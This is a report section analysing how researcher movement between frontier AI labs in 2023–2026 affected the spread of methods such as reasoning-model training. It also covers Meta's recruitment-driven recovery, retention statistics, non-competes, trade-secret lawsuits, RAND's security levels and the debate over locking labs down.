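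In November 2023 journalists reported that OpenAI had a project called Q\* that could solve school mathematics problems. The project's existence had leaked, but apparently not enough of the method for anyone to copy it. Shlegeris counts the ten months between those reports and the release of o1 as the time OpenAI kept the method secret, and he has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew it.

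If so, people who changed employers did not spread a valuable algorithmic insight for most of a year, even though senior people were leaving. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led much of its work on training models after their initial training to predict text, followed in August. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, five months after o1. Either man may have saved it some time, but Anthropic has not published when it began the work.

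The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were the quickest to follow o1, releasing early reasoning models in November 2024, although neither is known to have hired anyone from the o1 team. Google followed in December. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists gossip, recruitment and reconstruction from public information as ways such knowledge can spread. It also suggests that a breakthrough may prompt other labs to try the same thing by showing that it is possible, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for the Soviet Union.

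OpenAI gave its rivals clues to its method when it announced that it had used trial-and-error training and published graphs showing that longer thinking improved results. But it hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made distillation harder. Fortune (2025) reported that an American official nonetheless accused DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought DeepSeek's reasoning method was probably good enough without them.

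Other labs were already working towards the same goal. An introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with trial-and-error learning as a "holy grail" for many labs. In August 2024, a month before o1 appeared, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind published a study of how extra computation while answering improves results. Independent work and OpenAI's announcement therefore seem most likely to explain how quickly competitors followed. Private conversations may also have helped, but they leave little public evidence, unlike papers and job changes.

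## 2025 and 2026: what the movement of researchers did for the labs that hired them

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that disappointed most reviewers. Meta already had plenty of money and computers, so its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began changing its staff. In June the company paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the two men then offered researchers at other labs pay packages said to reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

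Meta seems to have hired more researchers from competing labs in these two years than any other lab, and most of them came within a few months. Its results before and after the hiring are therefore the best available test of how much recruits help a lab catch up, although much else changed at Meta in the same period.

### Who moved where

Thirteen researchers joined Meta in June 2025, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office, according to Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*. Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, also moved to Meta that summer. Zhao became chief scientist of Meta's new unit.

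The best-known moves of 2026 mostly took people to OpenAI and Anthropic. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI to found Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, went back to OpenAI early in the year. In June, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Lilian Weng then became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones.

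Metz moved to Meta in August, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. He had changed employers three times in about two years. Researchers like him wanted computing power and a say in what their lab built, as well as money. Axios reports that some thought they should use their bargaining power soon, because AI systems might take over more of their work.

Meta found it harder to keep people than to hire them. Several of its recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch, who came from Thinking Machines and was one of the best-paid employees in the industry, was leaving by September 2026. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new models and assistant.

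Nobody knows exactly how many researchers moved between frontier labs, because the labs don't publish staff lists. Keenable, an automated service that compiles answers from public web pages, produced at least six counts in the late summer of 2026. All of them start in January 2025, but they range from 14 moves to 68:

- Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* has 68 moves up to 20 August 2026 and includes technical leaders as well as researchers. Meta gained 29 people and lost 18.
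- Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* has 51 moves up to 27 August, all by researchers whom public sources name.
- Keenable's *The AI talent war* has 46 moves among eight labs up to September, 19 of them to Meta.
- The count that includes the Zurich office has 41 moves among seven labs up to 28 August, 24 of them to Meta.
- Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* has 27 moves up to 28 August, after the service merged duplicates and removed product executives and two moves it could not verify.
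- Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* has only 14 moves, along eight routes between labs, up to 27 August.

Different counting rules explain only some of the variation between the counts. The count of 46 covers the same seven labs as the count of 41, plus one more, over a slightly longer period, but it has five fewer moves to Meta. At least one of the two must therefore have missed people or included some wrongly. All six counts also depend on press reports, which rarely mention junior engineers changing jobs. In the four largest counts, about 40 to 60 per cent of the moves were to Meta, mainly because of its hiring in the summer of 2025.

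Companies that track employment profiles can include less famous staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured how many of each lab's recruits stayed. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that its figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. Another data company, Zeki, compared the number of researchers and advanced engineers joining each lab with the number leaving, as Fortune (2026) reported:

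| Lab | Recruits still there after two years | People who joined for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind had gained about 12 people for each one it lost in the spring of 2023. Such ratios depend heavily on growth, since a lab that doubles its staff will hire many more people than it loses even if people leave at an ordinary rate. Meta's low retention rate may also be partly due to its layoffs of about 21,000 employees in 2022 and 2023.

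Fortune (2025) reported from SignalFire's data that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. In the year to August 2026, Anthropic was still the most popular destination for people leaving DeepMind, hiring 25 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Meta and 14 per cent for OpenAI.

By then Anthropic also had the highest-scoring models, so the many of these researchers who moved there were not helping a weaker lab catch up, though they could tell Anthropic what other labs were trying.

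### Whether companies gain from hiring AI workers

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, studied the wider market for AI workers. They used a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries and searched job titles and descriptions for 213 terms related to AI. They recorded a link between two companies when someone left an AI job at one for a post at the other. They mapped these links for publicly listed companies in the United States, Europe and South-East Asia for each year from 2010 to 2022.

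They then gave each company a PageRank, a kind of score that Google first used to rank web pages:

PageRank of company i = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ (PageRank of company j × share of j's departing AI workers who joined i)

N is the number of companies, and the sum is over the companies that company i hired from. A company scores highly if it attracts a large share of the AI workers leaving other high-scoring companies.

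AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The tenth of companies that hired the most took 56 per cent of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. The figure for other workers stayed at about 83 per cent, so AI hiring remained less concentrated. The companies at the top also changed more often. Li and colleagues found that, in the United States, about 73 per cent of the companies in the top tenth by PageRank for AI workers were still there a year later, compared with 90 per cent for other workers.

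A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a company's PageRank score was associated with a market valuation about 2.3 per cent higher the following year, after adjusting for the company's assets and number of employees. The increase in earnings was smaller and could have been due to chance. Li and colleagues also matched 136 companies whose rank had risen sharply with similar companies whose rank had not. Over the following years, the companies that had risen were worth about 10 per cent more on average than their matches.

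A company's valuation depends on what investors expect, so these results don't show that recruits brought useful knowledge. A company with good prospects may attract both investors and job applicants, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares. Walmart and JPMorgan Chase were among its ten most central American companies, so many of the workers it counts probably applied existing AI methods instead of inventing new ones. The data also end in 2022, before most of the events this section covers.

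Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, come closer to measuring knowledge by looking at productivity. They used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers moving among some 16,000 American companies. They estimated how much a company's output, for given capital and labour, rose with the AI investments of the companies it had hired from. After allowing for workforce size, the benefit was two to three times as large as that from investments in other information technology.

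But companies gained little unless they hired from employers with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments. Wang and colleagues think workers at such employers learn a wider range of tasks and so have more to pass on. Their results were similar when they used differences in how states enforce non-competes to separate the effect of hiring from other influences. This is reasonable evidence that AI workers carry useful know-how between ordinary companies, but the effect may differ in size at frontier labs, which are few and unusual.

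### Meta before and after its recruits arrived

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into an index. Llama 4 Maverick, the better of the two models that Meta released in April 2025, scored 18 on it. A year later the new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, which scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). The best models from OpenAI and Google scored 57.

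Kahn reports that Meta's researchers had spent nine months rebuilding its methods from the ground up. Meta said that it could now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. If correct, this is a large improvement in technique, which is what one would expect experienced recruits to bring. But several other things could have produced part of the rise from 18 to 52:

- Maverick was not a reasoning model, whereas Muse Spark was Meta's first. OpenAI released both kinds of model in April 2025, which gives some idea of the difference. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of model ability, GPT-4.1 scores 137.6 without reasoning and o3 scores 147.3 with it. That gap of almost 10 points is larger than the gap of 8 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart.
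- DeepSeek had published its method for training a reasoning model in January 2025, only about three months before Llama 4 came out. Meta's old team had little time to use it. The new team could also study more than a year of later papers and open models.
- Meta spent heavily on computing as well as on salaries, and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres. Muse Spark itself was a small model, but more computers would also have allowed more experiments.
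- Other developers' models may have helped directly. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using openly released models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to train its next one.

Meta might also have recovered without replacing so many people. The old team had built earlier Llama models that were close to the best of their day, and a lab can have one bad year. Meta had also admitted using special versions of Llama 4 for some of its published scores, so it had management problems as well as gaps in technical knowledge. New leaders might have fixed some of these problems without bringing any secrets with them.

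The case for the recruits is that Meta needed more than money and computers. Llama 4 disappointed even though Meta had more of both than most of its competitors. People who had trained reasoning models elsewhere could tell Meta which published methods worked at large scale and which problems to expect. They probably saved it many failed experiments, though neither Meta nor its competitors have published anything showing how many.

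Meta's recruits look less important when Meta is compared with other labs that were catching up. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of labs with a model above 50 on its index rose from two in early June 2026 to six by mid-July. Meta's updated model scored 51. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 57 and came third overall, although Moonshot had hired far fewer researchers from American labs than Meta had. These July scores can't be compared directly with those from April, because the company switched the index to harder tests in mid-June (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

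Meta's models continued to improve. In September its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026), behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. Meta had released four versions in five months. The version already on general sale scored 61 and cost less to run than any other model that scored 59 or more.

Meta's competitors soon released better models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 22 September, according to Artificial Analysis, and in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second. In October Meta introduced a larger model, trained at a new data centre with a capacity of about a gigawatt. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports leading results on several tests of coding, memory and work as a personal assistant. Meta also found that the model did better than expected on tasks it had not been specially trained for, and attributed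 this to the larger and stronger base model. Computing power therefore probably contributed much of this later improvement.

In November Meta added a small model that, by Meta's estimate, matched the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) bases the comparison on Artificial Analysis' tests. At the end of 2026 Meta is clearly a frontier lab again, though not the leader, and is especially competitive on price.

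### DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent

DeepSeek came close to the frontier in January 2025 without a recruiting campaign like Meta's. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) tried to find out where DeepSeek's staff had learned their skills. They took the 223 people named on the company's first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a research catalogue that lists the institutions authors have published with.

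They found affiliations for 201 of the authors. Of these, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions and 49 had been at an American one at some point. Thirty-one of the 49 had spent just one year in the United States, and nine had stayed for at least five. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, published an update covering seven papers and 356 authors. The proportion with purely Chinese careers had hardly changed, at 145 of the 271 with known affiliations. Eighty had an American affiliation, and their work had been cited more than their colleagues'.

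American training therefore helped a minority of DeepSeek's staff, including some of its most accomplished researchers. But most of the 499 institutions in the 2025 study were universities, and only 17 were companies. Someone who spent a year at Stanford or New York University would have learned a great deal about AI research without seeing how OpenAI trained its models. These careers are evidence that DeepSeek benefited from American education, but only weak evidence that its researchers brought frontier labs' secrets with them.

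The data also contain some doubtful entries. The 2025 study lists Wenfeng Liang among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States. Published profiles of Liang, DeepSeek's founder, describe an education and career spent in China, so OpenAlex may have confused him with someone of the same name. The author lists also include people who were not researchers. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 30 worked on labelling data and 17 on business or compliance.

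Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave. About 70 per cent of the internationally mobile authors in the updated study ended up in China, but everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so a high figure was almost inevitable. A fair estimate would start with all the Chinese researchers who went to the United States, and Epoch AI reports that the great majority of them stay. It suggests pay is one reason, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

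Some senior people have nevertheless left American labs for Chinese companies. Yonghui Wu, a vice-president at Google DeepMind who had spent about 17 years at Google, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, early in 2025 to lead basic research on its AI models. Shunyu Yao, who had worked at OpenAI on agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), became chief AI scientist at Tencent, another large Chinese internet company, in December 2025. Both men had first-hand knowledge of recent American methods, which few of DeepSeek's authors seem to have had.

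Any effect is hard to see in the rankings so far. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, neither ByteDance nor Tencent had a model that scored as well. Moonshot's founder, Zhilin Yang, did his doctorate in the United States and worked at Google and Meta, but he returned to China several years before the current methods existed. Moonshot may have gained more from American models than from American staff, since Anthropic has accused it of training on Claude's outputs. Even so, ByteDance and Tencent might have fallen further behind without their recruits, as SMIC might have without Liang Mong-song.

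### How much there is for a recruit to bring

A researcher who changes employers can pass on only what the new employer does not already know. In one of the few attempts to estimate how much that is, Buck Shlegeris guesses that inside access to an AI company would be worth 2.5 months of foresight. He writes that the AI company staff he asked gave a similar figure on average. He also thinks an ordinary technical employee has more than half of the knowledge that the company's chief executive has and a well-connected outsider lacks.

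Shlegeris's estimate concerns information that would help him make AI safer, which differs from what would help a competitor. He would most like to know how labs train a model's character and how their managers respond to signs of trouble. He ranks algorithms and model design last, partly because most such secrets would not change his views about safety. A competing lab would probably rank them much higher. But a competitor also has less to learn, because it already knows far more than he does about training large models.

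The value of inside information also depends on how quickly labs release their models. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before the public saw it, and during that time employees knew something important that outsiders did not. Competition now forces labs to release models sooner, so Shlegeris expects employees' advantage to shrink in the near future. He thinks it could grow again if one company's AI systems sped up its research so much that it no longer had to release products quickly.

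AI models now lose first place quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes an analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI. GPT-4 led for about a year, until February 2024. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks. Of the models that have led since GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 lasted longest, at just over three months.

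Seven weeks is too short for recruitment to explain most of these changes. Epoch AI suggests three months as a rough length for a new training run, and a lab would first have to find out which methods worked. If a company hired someone on the day its competitor released a model, it could not normally use her knowledge to overtake that model seven weeks later, because its own model must already have been well under way. Recruits who arrived six months or a year earlier might have contributed, but some of the methods they knew would have been out of date by then. Their experience of running large projects would have stayed useful for longer.

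Developers that release their weights openly, many of them Chinese, stay fairly close behind, with their best models trailing the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That lag includes the effect of any staff they hired, so we can't use it to work out how long they would have taken without those hires. But researchers have more often moved to the richest American labs than to these companies, which suggests that the companies rely mainly on published work, the outputs of other models and their own research.

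Epoch AI doubts that knowledge from other labs can make up for a large difference in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need techniques ten times as efficient to produce an equally good model, and the leader can usually copy any efficient technique that the follower publishes. People also move both from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral and from smaller companies and universities to OpenAI.

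MiniMax and Zhipu also still use much more computing power on experiments than on the final training of their models. If they had learned from recruits and gossip which methods worked, they could have skipped many of those experiments. Some are probably unavoidable, because a method that suits one model may need adjustment for another. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model, in about seven months, using limited public information and without a recruit from DeepMind. Such a recruit might have shortened the work.

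Meta had as much computing power as almost anyone, so it could make better use of recruits than MiniMax or Zhipu. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had first passed that level in early February, so Meta was about two months behind them, compared with an average of four months for the open developers. Given the margin of error on Muse Spark's score, Meta's lag could be anywhere from zero to nearly five months.

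Without its recruits, Meta's old team might have followed the public route and ended up about as far behind as the open developers. In that case, the recruits and Meta's extra computers together saved it roughly two months. If the old team would have continued to struggle, the recruits may have saved it much more time. The kind of help they gave also matters, because an excellent researcher improves any lab she joins, even if she knows no secrets. An employer can't easily separate her general skill from what she learned in her last job.

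Recruits therefore appear to have contributed substantially to Meta's recovery, perhaps saving it several months, but much less to the progress of Chinese and open developers in catching up. Publication, independent research and access to other labs' models seem to explain more of that progress. Saving a few months can decide which frontier lab is ahead, because the median leading model keeps first place for seven weeks. It would have made little difference to SMIC, which was years behind TSMC.

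## What AI labs and governments have done to keep researchers and secrets in place

Google DeepMind has paid some researchers in Britain not to work for competitors after resigning. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that their non-compete agreements typically lasted six months for people working on Google's Gemini models and up to a year for senior researchers. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone at DeepMind contacted him every week, desperate to get out of a non-compete. Google said it used the agreements selectively.

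English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but lost office the next year without passing it.

If Buck Shlegeris is right that inside access to a lab gives about 2.5 months of foresight, most of what a researcher knows about her old employer's plans will be out of date after six months of enforced leave. Her judgement about which experiments to run will stay useful for longer, so enforced leave protects specific secrets better than tacit knowledge. It also delays departures without preventing them, and DeepMind was still losing many people in 2026.

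Google can't enforce a non-compete clause against its staff in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic also have their headquarters. Since 2024 the state has refused to enforce non-competes even if the employee signed them elsewhere, though it is unclear how much this would help a DeepMind researcher who moved there from London. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, adopted a nationwide ban on non-competes in April 2024. A Texas court struck it down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025.

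### Pay that vests over time

Labs in California can still make it expensive to leave. They pay researchers partly in shares, which employees earn in instalments, often over four years, and those who leave early give up the rest. In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI had promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers bonuses paid over two years, some worth millions of dollars.

A competitor that wants a researcher badly enough can compensate her for the shares she gives up by leaving. Vesting therefore works best against employers with less money and does little to stop a company like Meta. Competition for staff has also weakened vesting. New employees at technology companies often have to wait a year before any shares vest. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in 2025 and abolished it that December, according to the Wall Street Journal.

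In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from these agreements.

### What the courts have found

Employers can also sue people who take secrets with them. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers think AI companies increasingly sue because they compete hard for engineers and have few other legal protections for their technology.

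In the most serious case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large data centres, but did not include instructions for training a frontier model. Ding pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. While still employed at Google, he worked with one Chinese technology company and founded another. His lawyers argued that the documents were not secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

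In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, alleging that he had copied confidential files, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor while xAI made sure that he no longer had its files. This was an emergency order, issued before the court had decided whether he had stolen anything.

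xAI then sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited Li and others to obtain xAI's source code and its methods for building data centres. Judge Lin dismissed the case in June 2026. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports, she ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets. xAI had already revised its complaint once and did not get another chance, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. It had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

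The ruling left open whether any employee had taken files, but it suggests how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible. When a company hires someone who knows a competitor's secrets, the competitor has to connect those secrets to something the company did. Copied files leave a trace on a computer, but a researcher who remembers that a method failed leaves no such evidence, even though this may be the most useful thing she knows.

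Apple's dispute with OpenAI is larger but concerns consumer devices, not methods for training AI. In the summer of 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, alleging that they used its secrets to help develop OpenAI's hardware. Tan had spent 24 years at Apple, where he helped lead the design of the iPhone and Apple Watch. Apple later claimed that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI, Tan and Liu deny the allegations.

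At a hearing in October, Judge Edward Davila indicated that he was "highly likely" to order OpenAI not to use the disputed information before the trial. *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) reports that OpenAI then voluntarily agreed not to use it. Apple has since described this agreement as a court order. OpenAI must also give Apple details of its recruitment practices and how its employees use their devices, according to *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (AppleInsider, 2026).

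OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), OpenAI claims that Apple rehired a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and had seen its plans for future devices. Apple denies using him to obtain confidential information. OpenAI also accuses Apple of encouraging staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then making it hard for them to separate work and personal material when they leave. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Apple can therefore accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft. No court has yet found that either company stole anything. Apple's claims are due to go to trial in July 2027, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

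According to that headline, about 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI. The lawsuit may discourage others, but like most trade-secret suits, it began after the move it was meant to punish.

### Travel limits

Governments can restrict people in ways that employers cannot. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain an executive and use him as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon after that some employees of DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports.

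Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how many people these limits cover. The limits resemble Britain's eighteenth-century ban on emigrating artisans, but a modern state can control its borders far better. They may do more to keep researchers in the country than to protect secrets. DeepSeek was publishing its main methods at the time, so an American lab could read about them without meeting its staff. But a researcher who can't travel can't easily take a job in California, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to the United States stay there.

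Travel limits also have a drawback for the country that imposes them. Researchers who stay at home miss conferences and informal conversations, where they might have learned more than they gave away.

US rules issued in October 2022 require American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China, and some engineers left their jobs there as a result. The rules apply to chip production, so they did not stop Yonghui Wu or Shunyu Yao from leaving American AI labs for ByteDance and Tencent.

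### Protecting an idea inside the lab

The definition of algorithmic insights at the start of this report comes from a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which RAND, an American research organisation, published in July 2026. It covers ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it. It excludes model weights, raw data and anything already public.

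They list four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks:

- Size: a person can remember a trick that takes two sentences to explain, but not tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access: the risk grows with the number of employees who need the insight for their work.
- Location: an insight may exist in code, documents, slides or someone's memory, and often in several of these at once.
- Visibility from outside: competitors can see that a model reasons before it answers, but a subtle change to its training may leave no visible sign.

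A lab can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but not an idea that its researchers need to discuss every day. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the smallest. The central idea of the transformer, for example, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and the rest separately. The experts judged which of 44 ways to steal an insight would be feasible for attackers of different strengths. They thought even the weakest attacker, one person with a few days and $1,000, could exploit what former employees know. They worried most about methods that work through people, including bribery, planted job applicants and friendly conversations designed to draw out information.

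Most of the 20 worked in security, and only one had expertise in AI research, so they are better informed about how secrets leak than about how much a precaution would slow research.

The study then sets out five security levels. Each is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before and includes all the earlier measures:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
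|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with several days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions on important devices |
| 2 | A skilled hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for people who leave |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement; screening of recruits |
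| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million | Soundproof rooms; two people present for access to the most sensitive work; limits on foreign travel |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Isolated buildings; government-style vetting; no remote work; possibly living quarters on site |

RAND says only that a system at the fifth level could plausibly stop most of these operations, which is a weaker claim than the table's heading suggests.

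The central measure is compartmentalization, or dividing secret knowledge so that each worker sees only what the job requires. This reduces what each person can take to a new employer, though it doesn't stop anyone from resigning. Manchester's machine-makers relied on the same effect in the 1820s when they divided their work among several trades.

At level 2, compartmentalization is just a habit of telling other teams only what they need to know. At level 3, it becomes written rules, which computers help to enforce. At level 4, each compartment is also encrypted separately, and at level 5, no one may work in more than one of the most secret compartments.

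Limiting what researchers can see of each other's work hurts AI research more than some other work because a good AI result often depends on combining several things. A researcher who can't see how a colleague prepared the data may misunderstand why a model improved, and two teams may run the same failed experiment. The Soviet bomb project had a similar problem when Kurchatov could not tell his physicists where his ideas came from.

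The top two levels would also affect researchers' private lives. Level 4 would require them to report certain relationships, follow rules on social media and publication, and work remotely only from approved places. At level 5, a lab would keep its restrictions in force even during an emergency that stopped work. Its buildings and vetting programmes could take years to set up and might require government help. The experts largely agreed that such measures were costly and that strong security required them, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them. Those from intelligence mostly considered physical protections such as soundproofing essential against states, but some cybersecurity specialists doubted this.

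Labs have adopted parts of this approach. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic limited how many people knew about each of its methods for getting more out of its computers. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI employees working on o1 had to check that colleagues were allowed to know about it before discussing it in shared offices. These practices resemble levels 2 and 3, and may help explain why o1's method stayed secret for ten months while senior people were leaving.

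### Aschenbrenner's case for locking labs down

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for much stricter security at AI labs. He predicted in his essay series Situational Awareness that within 12 to 24 months, American labs would leak to China the main breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). He complained that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, that they gossiped at parties, and that a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million.

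He thought labs could protect their secrets because only dozens of people at a lab needed the details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and monitor closely. He pointed out that trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could destroy a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. To protect against foreign intelligence services, he wanted government-run vetting, guarded workplaces and much less freedom for staff to leave.

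Secrecy matters in his argument because methods improve quickly. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth about ten times as much computing power. He also thought a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of a month or two would force it to rush.

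He replied to the objection that security slows research by arguing that it is better to progress at 90 per cent of full speed and keep the results than to lose all of them. He thought every lab should have to accept the 10 per cent slowdown, because a single lab would be reluctant to accept it if its American competitors did not.

This comparison assumes that everything leaks without strict security and nothing leaks with it. If security makes less difference to leaks, its benefit is smaller. A lab slowed by 10 per cent loses about 2.4 months of progress over two years, so strict security would need to delay followers by at least that long to be worthwhile. If inside knowledge saves a follower only a few months, the slowdown could roughly cancel out the benefit of security. Strict security looks much better if a future secret would save a follower years.

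### The case for letting researchers leave

Turnover spreads good methods and saves other labs from repeating failed experiments. It also makes it harder for one lab to dominate. Anthropic's founders trained a model close to the frontier within about a year of leaving OpenAI. A one-year non-compete could have kept them from doing that work for the whole period, and investors might have backed someone else. Meta's recovery after Llama 4 depended partly on people other labs would have preferred to keep.

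The leading lab can also benefit when researchers change employers, as OpenAI did when it hired Jason Wei and Noam Brown. Economists who compared American states found that stricter non-competes were associated with fewer inventions overall, which suggests that a country could slow its own labs by tying researchers to them.

Researchers' freedom to leave is also a check on how a lab behaves. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products. A lab that expects its best people to quit over a decision has a reason to reconsider it. Aschenbrenner's plan would make it harder for researchers to leave and to explain why.

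Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about China, but most of the benefits of turnover come from moves between American or European labs. A government could therefore try to restrict moves to Chinese companies and allow others. That would preserve much of the competition, but each domestic move also gives another lab secrets to protect, and a foreign spy needs to find only the lab with the weakest security.

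### What happened to the predicted leaks

Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in June 2026. He had expected the next breakthrough to come from methods such as trial-and-error learning, which OpenAI's o1 used. DeepSeek had its own version by January 2025, so China had one of the breakthroughs he wanted to protect within eight months of his warning. But a leak from OpenAI's staff does not seem to have been the main reason. None of the court cases above shows a Chinese lab learning a frontier training method from another lab's staff.

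The offers of $100 million or more did come, but the best-known were from Meta. Wu's and Yao's moves to Chinese companies have had little visible effect so far.

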